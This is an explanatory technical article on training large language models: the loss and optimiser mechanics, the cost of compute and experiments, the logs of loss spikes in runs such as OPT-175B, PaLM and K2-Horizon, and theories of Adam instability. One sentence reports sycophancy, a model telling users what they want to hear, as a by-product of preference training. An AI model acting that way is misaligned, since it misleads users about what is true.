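# Unpredictability and trial and error in training large language models

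## What does training a large language model involve, and what about it is hard to predict?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. To train one, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the network until those probabilities fit an enormous body of writing. Training the largest models occupies tens of thousands of processors for months, and nobody can predict exactly how it will go. The process may break down partway. Even when it runs smoothly, developers discover much of what the finished model can do and how it behaves only afterwards. To deal with this uncertainty, they train small trial models, fit curves to the results, and fix problems in the main run while it is under way.

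### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they include common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, though some are larger. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used about 250,000 for most of its models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). At each position in a text, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

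Training needs a number for how wrong those probabilities were. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which here comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of this penalty over all $n$ tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity, $e^{L}$, expresses the loss on a more readable scale. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. The perplexity is exactly 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last probability had been 0.001 instead, the perplexity would have been 20, because one very low probability can raise the average sharply. Researchers often report the loss on text that they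 kept out of training and call it log-perplexity. Comparing two models by loss or perplexity is fair only if both are tested on the same text, split into the same tokens.

### What happens in a training step

The adjustable numbers in the network are its parameters, or weights. At each step, software feeds the model a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the update as

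$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps on batches of about 33.5 million tokens, which makes 15.1 trillion tokens in all.

Developers of large models rarely use that plain rule, and most use Adam or a close variant instead. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and sets the step in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. A parameter with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients, and a parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. AdamW, the most common version, also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

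The learning rate changes over the run. It starts near zero and rises for the first few thousand steps (the warmup), because the weights begin as random numbers and Adam's averages are at first based on very few gradients. Later it is lowered, often to a tenth of its peak, so that the weights can settle. Some developers hold it at the peak for the whole main run and lower it afterwards. Engineers also use gradient clipping as a precaution. If the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) exceeds a threshold, usually 1.0, the software scales the whole gradient down to that threshold without changing its direction. Before the run, engineers choose the peak learning rate, batch size, clipping threshold and many similar settings, called hyperparameters, which are not learned during training.

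Numerical precision and checkpoints become important when something goes wrong. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. In the common format, bf16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged after rounding. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and add the updates there. They also save the state of the run at regular intervals, as checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, as in K2-Horizon, a crash destroys less than a tenth of a percent of the run. If the trouble began before the latest checkpoint, engineers can roll back to an earlier one and resume from there.

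Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 192 experts. The router picks 8 of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token, so the model uses only about 23.6 billion parameters per token.

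### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast corpus of text. This stage takes most of the computing and produces a model that continues text well but is awkward to use for anything else.

Mid-training comes next. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data such as code and mathematics, with some general text still mixed in. In this phase, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens. Its developers also lowered the learning rate and lengthened the stretch of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000.

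Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Part of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### The cost of a run

A simple rule gives the computing that pretraining needs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks trends in AI, derives it by counting operations. Each connection in the network takes two arithmetic operations, or FLOP, to produce a prediction: one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

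$$C\approx 6\,N\,D$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ the number of active parameters. For 23.6 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens,

$$C\approx 6\times(23.6\times10^{9})\times(15.1\times10^{12})\approx 2.1\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Using all 379 billion parameters instead would overstate the answer sixteenfold. The rule is still approximate. The figure of 23.6 billion omits the final layer that produces the logits, which would add 6 or 7%, and the formula ignores some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that lets the model use earlier tokens when processing each token.

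*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollar costs by assuming chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, pretraining runs that reach 15 to 35% of that peak, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, the example needs 1.7 to 4 million chip-hours and costs $3 million to $12 million.

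A rich company could pay that several times over, but frontier runs cost too much to repeat twenty times to find the best learning rate. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. At the same rental prices, the run would have cost about $130 million using the low ends of both ranges and about $1.2 billion using the high ends. The real figure is probably well inside that range, since all the estimates would have to be off in the same direction to reach either end.

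### Why developers have to experiment

Theory doesn't supply the best settings for training a large language model, so developers need more than one run to find them. They know the update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, but Simon and colleagues argue that training is still hard to predict because billions of parameters interact nonlinearly, on data that nobody has managed to describe in simple terms. They expect a real theory to emerge, but concede that methods still come "largely through trial and error rather than first principles".

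Theory helps developers work out how one setting should change with another. For plain gradient descent on random batches, the learning rate should double when the batch size doubles; for optimisers like Adam, it should grow with the square root of the batch size. A similar result applies to the width of the network, the number of units in each layer. Theorists write the learning rate as $\eta=\eta_0\cdot\text{width}^{c}$ and can derive the exponent $c$, but the starting value $\eta_0$ has to come from trials, usually on smaller models. The derivation strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it does not fully explain why the method works as well as it does on real ones.

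*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted several models of how loss depends on hyperparameters as networks grow, and none worked consistently. This is partly for an encouraging reason. Larger networks were less sensitive to their hyperparameters, so there was less variation to explain, and ignoring size did nearly as well. But the largest network tested had 268 million parameters, about a ninetieth of the active parameter count in the example above.

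Choices about data are also hard to make by reasoning alone. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, gives scientific papers as an example. Adding papers to the training data often doesn't help and can make small models worse, even though papers are dense with knowledge and seem like ideal training text. The reason may be that their style is so narrow. The team's rule was to test every change to a working recipe before adopting it. But the parts of a recipe interact, and there are too many combinations to test them all, so even a careful team can only partly check its recipe.

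### How much of the cost is experiment

Lourie and colleagues state that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final run, and they cite an analysis by Denain and Wu. That analysis extends an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion, and the final runs of its released models at roughly a tenth of that. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The estimate also depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

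Denain and Wu then checked two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough guess for one video model.

These numbers support a slightly weaker claim than the one Lourie and colleagues make. The remaining 77 to 90% also covers producing synthetic training text, basic research, and models that the companies never released. The figures also measure dollars rather than computing operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher.

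López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, obtained records of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the research lab Kyutai. Final training used less than 4% of the computing, while design and tuning used 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. Because the main speech model was a new kind of system, the whole effort behind it used about 40 times as much computing as its final run, compared with only about 6.5 times for the fairly ordinary text model underneath it.

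SmolLM3's final run used more compute than its experiments. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook, experiments and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, a little more than half as many as the final run. SmolLM3 was a small model with a well-tried design, trained on a great deal of text, and one would expect such a model to need the least experimenting. So experiments seem to use most of the compute at frontier companies and for new designs, but not in every case.

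The size of the final training run is also a poor guide to the total effort. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

After those experiments, a developer about to start a large run is still unsure about four things, and a good forecast of one does not predict the others.

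The most immediate uncertainty is whether the run will stay stable. The loss should fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Sometimes it jumps, which is called a loss spike, but it usually comes back down. It can also climb and not recover unless engineers intervene, which is called divergence.

Developers' best tool for prediction is the scaling law, a formula fitted to small runs that gives the loss a stable run will reach with a larger model or more data. It works for a fixed recipe, so if developers change the data or the design along with the size, they have to fit the formula again.

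The model's abilities are harder to forecast than its loss, because the loss is an average over every token. Most tokens have nothing to do with, say, finding a flaw in a proof, so a large change in that ability can barely change the average. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of downstream tasks, the tests of ability that developers care about, improved with scale in a regular way.

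Finally, it is hard to predict which of the things a model can do it will actually do. A model that can give a correct answer may still tell users what they want to hear. Krishnamurthy treats this sycophancy as a by-product of training on human preferences, which developers introduced to make models more helpful. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating themselves in endless loops. To suppress the loops, the team had to add another stage of training, built from examples of the models' own looping.

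## What do the logs of large training runs show?

Stability is the first of the four uncertainties that engineers run into, and a few developers have published training records detailed enough for outsiders to follow it step by step. In some of these runs, most of the instability occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded, so the final loss curve doesn't show it.

### OPT-175B and PaLM

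*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The team copied most settings from GPT-3, partly to lower the risk of instability, and released the 114-page logbook that the on-call engineers kept during the run. The logbook covers 63 days, from November 2021 to January 2022. According to *OPT 175B*, a short technical note on the run, the chips spent only 52 to 59% of that time training. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts.

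The loss also diverged more than once. The engineers usually responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, so they set part of the learning-rate schedule during the run. To choose the checkpoint, they watched a number called the loss scalar. They stored OPT-175B's weights in a 16-bit format in which very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a large factor (the scalar) before computing gradients, and reduced the factor when a gradient became too large for the format. When the loss diverged, the scalar tended to collapse towards zero and the final layer's output values tended to jump. The engineers therefore restarted from checkpoints where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which those values shrank.

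They also cut the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 early on, which helped. They tried replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scalar helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

A run of this size can go more smoothly. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a 176-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, that had a single loss spike and recovered from it quickly.

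Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training. The Google team's response became the standard one. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. When the team fed the skipped data to the model later in training, there was again no spike. The spikes seem to have needed particular data and a particular state of the model at the same time. The team's result is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that some documents destabilise a model whenever it is trained on them.

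Later developers adapted the remedy. Falcon-180B's developers skipped a billion tokens after a spike, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). The developers of Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, skip only the affected update and return its data to later batches at random, which makes sense if the data themselves are harmless. Their report, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), still concludes that spikes are hard to eliminate completely. It distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores almost to chance. *SPAM* (2025), which proposes a modified Adam, calls restarting and skipping the most widely adopted remedy but criticizes it for requiring frequent checkpoints and people to watch the run.

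Molybog and colleagues at Meta also tried to reproduce PaLM's spikes on different hardware with different code and data. The loss of their 546-billion-parameter model spiked prominently, though it usually recovered within about a dozen steps without help. A 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no explosive divergence. This suggests that instability grows with size, although the largest model also used batches 32 times as big as the smallest one's.

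### K2-Horizon

The K2 Team's report on *K2-Horizon* gives a much fuller record. It covers six models, includes the branches of training that the team abandoned, and counts spikes by one rule throughout. The rule comes from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the team's previous model, and assigns each step a score:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a window of preceding steps equal to 1% of the run. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ measures the noise as the median distance between the losses in that window and their rolling median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. So the score measures how far the loss is above its recent median, in units of typical noise. A spike episode starts when the score passes 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

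The test is sensitive to small rises in loss. In one of the team's examples, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a score of about 15. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and a rise of 0.06 would have been enough to count.

In the table, "kept" episodes lie on the path that led to the final model, and "discarded" ones lie on abandoned branches. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints. The team trained its largest model, which it labels 375B, in two phases with different data.

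| Model | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rewind (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B (mixture-of-experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
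| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

In phase 1 of the 375B model, 184 of the 267 episodes, or 69%, were on discarded branches. The deepest rewind, 4,217 steps, discarded about 141 billion tokens of training, a little under 1% of the whole pretraining run. Most of the spikes that remained were short, and half lasted four steps or fewer. A few of the discarded ones were much worse. At step 84,114 the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it was still above its normal level more than 400 steps later, when the branch ended. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without a spike.

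An automatic monitor handled some of this. It checked the recent loss every half hour. If the loss was above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 for at least one of them, the monitor relaunched the run from the last checkpoint before those steps.

Near the end of phase 1 this stopped working. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and this time the run got through. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520, where the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. It got past this point only after a rollback to step 200,000. (The team leaves the monitor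 free to loop like this on purpose, since repeated failures at one step tell an engineer that the checkpoint is bad.)

These replays are consistent with the PaLM result. If the run read the same text each time, as replays normally do, then that text usually destabilized the model restarted from step 199,500 but not the one restarted from step 196,000, so the model saved at step 199,500 was already fragile some 40 steps before the problem appeared in its loss. One attempt in six from that checkpoint got past step 199,542, probably because rounding differs slightly between runs on thousands of processors.

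The team counts a spike again each time a replay hits it, so the table includes repeats. If nearly all of the forty-odd resumes from step 200,500 ended in a spike, that stretch of training accounts for about a fifth of the 184 discarded episodes.

To look for an early warning of spikes, the team modelled the chance of one starting at each step as a function of the gradient norm over the preceding 100 steps. Only the norm over the last ten steps was measurably associated with spikes. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike nearly doubled (a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second). The rise comes so soon before the spike that it may be the start of the spike itself, so the team doesn't treat it as an independent warning.

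The 7B model is the oddest entry in the table. It was rolled back 43 times, compared with 13 for the 32B model, and one of its rewinds covered 2% of the run. Both models were trained on identical batches at every step, so the data cannot explain the difference, and if size were the cause, the larger model should have had more rollbacks. The 7B model's learning rate was twice the 32B's, but the 3.7B model's was higher still, and it was rolled back only once. The number of rollbacks also depends partly on the team's decisions. The 3.7B model had more than twice as many kept episodes as the 32B, but the team let nearly all of them pass without a rollback.

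The timing of the spikes gives a better clue. *K2-V2* describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose spikes fell overwhelmingly in the first 40% of training. In K2-Horizon, 91% of the 0.9B model's episodes fell in that part of the run, compared with 43% to 67% for the other models. The K2-V2 and 0.9B runs gradually lowered the learning rate from its peak, while all the others held it there throughout. The team suspects that the constant learning rate let spikes continue late into training, which seems likely, though the runs also differed in size and data.

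## How do the learning rate and the optimiser cause instability?

The replays of PaLM and K2-Horizon suggest that a model can become fragile before any problem appears in its loss. This can happen when the learning rate becomes too large for the shape of the loss around the current weights. Researchers understand this mechanism very well, at least in simple cases.

### The stability threshold

Take a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{a}{2}w^2$, which is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. The number $a$ is the curvature, and a larger $a$ means steeper sides. The gradient is $aw$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

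$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta a w=(1-\eta a)\,w$$

Every step multiplies the weight by the same number. The weight shrinks towards zero if that number is between −1 and 1, and training diverges once $\eta a$ exceeds 2.

With $a=10$, the limit is $\eta=0.2$. At $\eta=0.19$ the multiplier is −0.9, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.729. It overshoots the bottom each time but lands a little closer, and after 50 steps it is about 0.005 from zero. At $\eta=0.21$ the multiplier is −1.1. After 50 steps the same weight reaches about 117, and the loss has grown nearly 14,000-fold.

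In a network with billions of weights, the curvature depends on the direction and is described by the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. Near any point, the Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in which the loss behaves like separate one-weight bowls, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of those bowls. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them, so the steepest bowl sets the limit. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and its stability threshold is $2/\eta$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.11, just over the limit of 0.1, the weights diverge in the steep direction while still converging in the shallow one.

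### The edge of stability

A network's loss is only roughly bowl-shaped, and its curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of small image classifiers, training them on the whole dataset at every step to remove the noise of random batches. They found that the sharpness nearly always rose while it was below $2/\eta$, and they call this rise progressive sharpening. In one network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

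At practical learning rates, the sharpness soon reached $2/\eta$. The weights then swung back and forth along the steepest direction, and the loss spiked. For most of the remaining training, the sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$ and the loss kept falling, though it bounced from step to step. This regime is called the edge of stability. If the loss surface had been exactly quadratic, the run would have diverged. When the team cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began climbing again, from 200 towards the new threshold of 300.

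Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a survey from November 2026, gives the usual explanation of why such runs survive. Let $q$ be the size of the swing in the steepest direction and $s$ the sharpness. Near the threshold, a simple model is

$$q_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta s)\,q,\qquad s_{\text{new}}-s=\eta\alpha-\eta c\,q^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the steady upward drift of the sharpness and $c$ measures how strongly a swing reduces it. Above the threshold the swings grow, and once they are large enough the term $c\,q^2$ outweighs the drift and pulls the sharpness back down. The swings then die away and the sharpness starts to rise again.

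Cohen and colleagues could not explain why networks sharpen. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), a network's sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would eventually stabilise, and only if the learning rate is low enough to allow the rise.

### The catapult

A model with only two weights can produce a loss spike. Farid works through one that Lewkowycz and colleagues introduced in 2020, with the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The loss is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1, so the solutions form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 where both weights equal 1 and grows as they become more unequal.

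With $\eta=0.95$, the threshold $2/\eta$ is 2.11. Farid starts near $w_1=1.6$ and $w_2=0.4$, where the curvature is 2.74. The product of the weights starts at 0.64, and the first two steps take it to about 1.65 and then −0.15, so the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66. These large steps also move the weights towards the flatter part of the valley, where the loss falls again and the model settles at a solution with curvature 2.01, just under the threshold.

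Training recovers from this kind of catapult without intervention, and the model ends up in a flatter region of the loss landscape than before. But if the learning rate is above a second, higher threshold, the model diverges.

### The threshold for Adam

Adam complicates the picture because it rescales the gradient. For a parameter with gradient $g_t$, its two running averages are

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

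and the step is $-\eta\,m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual $\beta_1$ is 0.9. The average $m$ is the first moment, or momentum, and $v$ is the second moment.

Dividing by $\sqrt v$ rescales the curvature too. For one parameter, the number that counts is about $a/\sqrt v$, and for a whole network it is the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian, the preconditioned sharpness. Momentum also helps, because gradients that flip sign at every step largely cancel in the average. The threshold becomes

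$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

or $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1=0.9$. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this higher threshold is part of the reason why Adam is so forgiving.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the preconditioned sharpness of several image networks rose to $38/\eta$ and stayed there. At low learning rates, this happened through a cycle in which crossing $38/\eta$ produced large gradients, which raised $v$ and brought the preconditioned sharpness back down. The ordinary sharpness kept rising meanwhile, so Adam can move into much sharper regions than gradient descent can. At higher learning rates, the network instead escaped to a flatter region, much as in a catapult.

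Something similar happens in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked the curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, using a measure that takes less compute than sharpness. The curvature fell early in training and then rose throughout pretraining and mid-training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) used simulation to estimate the lowest learning rate at which GPT-large's updates would diverge. In runs with peak learning rates up to 0.00125, this limit was between 0.9 and 1.2 times the rate in use at 29 of 30 checkpoints. In runs with higher peaks, the rate in use was more than 10% above the estimated limit at 44 of 50 checkpoints.

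So it is normal for a run to be close to the threshold, and crossing it does not by itself reliably signal trouble. Farid found the same in a tiny transformer trained by plain gradient descent. Across 144 successful runs, the sharpness ended a median of 7% above $2/\eta$. The curvature often exceeded $2/\eta$ in several directions at once, but its average along the steps the model took was almost exactly $2/\eta$.

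### How Adam's second moment lags

Adam's second moment adapts slowly, and large spikes may need this extra weakness. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that $m$ and $v$ are both 1 and the update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is also 1. (Adam's correction for the first few steps no longer matters by then.) Now one batch produces a gradient of 100. The first moment becomes $0.9+0.1\times100=10.9$. What happens next depends on $\beta_2$:

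| | $\beta_2=0.999$ | $\beta_2=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ after the large gradient | 11.0 | 501 |
| $\sqrt v$ | 3.32 | 22.4 |
| Update at that step (normally 1) | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| Total movement over ten steps (normally 10) | about 22 | about 4 |
| Update 200 steps later | 0.33 | 1.0 |

With $\beta_2=0.999$, the second moment $v$ rises too little to offset the gradient spike, so the parameter moves more than three times as far as usual, and momentum keeps moving it in the same direction. $v$ then falls so slowly that hundreds of steps later the parameter is still updating at a third of its normal speed. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $v$ rises enough to make the update smaller than usual.

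The update of 3.3 is close to the largest that a single shock can cause here, since even a gradient of 10,000 would give 3.2. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025) argues that such oversized updates are rare for any one parameter but likely to occur somewhere in a large model, and that one affected parameter can disrupt the others connected to it. If each parameter independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of such an update at each step, a model with a billion parameters would have at least one in 63% of its steps.

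*SPAM* measured these shocks in language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. During the first 1,000 steps, it counted every gradient value that was more than 50 times its average size. Some were 1,000 times the typical size, and they coincided with small bumps in the loss. Setting the outliers to zero improved the final perplexity of the 60-million-parameter model by a fraction of a point, so the shocks do some harm. But none of these runs had a severe spike, and whether the shocks also cause the spikes in large models is untested.

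### Gradients that shrink before a spike

Molybog and colleagues proposed in 2023 that instability can also start when gradients become too small. In their 546-billion-parameter model, the gradients of some early layers fell below $\varepsilon$, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update that was set to $10^{-8}$. The constant then dominated the denominator, and those layers almost stopped changing. Because the layers barely changed and the batches were huge, each gradient closely resembled the previous one.

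In a healthy layer, the values of $m/\sqrt v$ form a bell curve around zero. When each parameter's gradient hardly changes from step to step, the values gather in two peaks near −1 and 1. If an unusual batch then lifts the gradients above $\varepsilon$, the small constant in the denominator, $\varepsilon$ no longer keeps the updates small, and nearly every parameter in the layer takes a full-sized step at the same time. For example, with $\beta_2=0.95$ as in these runs, a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ gives an update of about 0.01, but if the next gradient is $10^{-7}$, the update jumps to 0.31. Such a step follows little more than the signs of the gradient, so it points mostly away from the direction that lowers the loss. It makes the next gradient even larger, which sets off a chain reaction.

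This theory explains much of what engineers saw. Skipping a batch removes the trigger, and the same batch is harmless later if the layer is no longer primed. The team found no two-peaked layers in their 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, which had no explosive spikes. The theory does not explain why the loss sometimes recovers and sometimes stays high. The team blamed Adam because every large run used it, but they had no similar run with a different optimiser for comparison.

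In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also start from shrinking gradients, but focus on the lag in $v$. As gradients shrink, so does $\sqrt v$, and dividing by a smaller number makes the effective step larger. They trained one weight on a simple bowl with $a=1$, where the curvature never changes, and Adam still produced spikes. At every learning rate they tried, the spike came when $\eta/\sqrt v$ reached about 38, matching the threshold given above.

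In one of these runs, with $\beta_2=0.99$, the weight crossed the threshold at step 782 and its gradients began to grow. They were still too small to affect $v$, which kept falling until step 845. At the measured rate of decay, the effective step size grew by more than a third over those 63 steps, though it was already too large at the start. When the team set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.5, $v$ responded immediately and the weight only oscillated.

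This suggests that training can stay at the threshold without constant spikes because brief crossings cause only small oscillations, while long ones cause spikes. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, the curvature along the gradient stayed over the threshold for three steps in a row at each of the seven spikes, and at no other time. This match is partly hindsight, because the test for each step uses the step after it. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent.

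This explanation can't fully account for spikes in the largest runs. For years, developers have mostly used a $\beta_2$ of about 0.95, at which a past gradient's contribution to $v$ halves in about 14 steps, compared with nearly 700 at 0.999. The 546-billion-parameter model was trained with $\beta_2=0.95$ and still had loss spikes.

The two theories also give opposite advice about $\varepsilon$. Molybog and colleagues suggest making it smaller, so that layers with tiny gradients keep updating. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which limits the size of the effective step. Both could be right about their own networks, because the gradients in the small network were around $10^{-2}$ before the spike, a million times larger than the $\varepsilon$ in the big one.

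### Why the usual precautions only partly work

**Clipping** protects against a batch that makes the whole gradient unusually large. It helps because it shrinks that step's gradient relative to those of neighbouring steps. Shrinking every step's gradient by the same factor would have no effect, because the factor would cancel in $m/\sqrt v$.

Gradient-norm clipping misses shocks confined to a few parameters. In a model with a billion parameters and a gradient norm of 0.5, a typical gradient value is about 0.000016. If one of these values grew 1,000-fold, the norm would rise by only 0.05%, leaving it far below the usual clipping threshold of 1.0. Clipping also does nothing while gradients are small and $v$ is decaying, which is when instability begins according to Bai and colleagues. In K2-Horizon, the gradient norm showed no sign of a coming spike until the last ten steps before it.

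SPAM therefore clips each parameter's gradient separately. If $g^2/v$ exceeds a limit $\theta$, it cuts the gradient's magnitude to $\sqrt{\theta v}$ and keeps its sign. With $\theta=100$ and $v=1$, a gradient of 100 becomes 10.

**Warmup** gives the model time to move to a flatter region. The threshold $38/\eta$ is 380,000 at a learning rate of 0.0001 but 38,000 at 0.001, so a model that is stable at the low rate might become unstable if switched suddenly to the high one. In the 2022 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, translation transformers were trained with a 40,000-step warmup, and their preconditioned sharpness fell along with the threshold. A transformer design known to be less stable still failed near the end of the warmup. Warmup also can't prevent instability that develops long after it ends.

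**Lowering the learning rate** immediately raises the threshold, which is probably why it helped OPT-175B recover from several divergences. The relief may be temporary, since the curvature tends to rise toward the new threshold. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimated the sharpness of five language models by adding random noise to their weights and measuring how much their predictions changed. It concluded that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes models sharper, and it links this sharpness to more forgetting when developers fine-tune the models. Bai and colleagues also proved that a common way of gradually lowering the learning rate cannot keep Adam stable forever on their one-weight bowl if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1.

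**Resetting the moments** removes what remains of an old shock from the averages. SPAM does this at regular intervals, and its paper reports better results than Adam for models up to 1 billion parameters. Right after a reset, the averages are based on very few gradients, as at the start of training, so each reset needs its own warmup of 150 steps. A shock soon after a reset still distorts the averages until the next reset.

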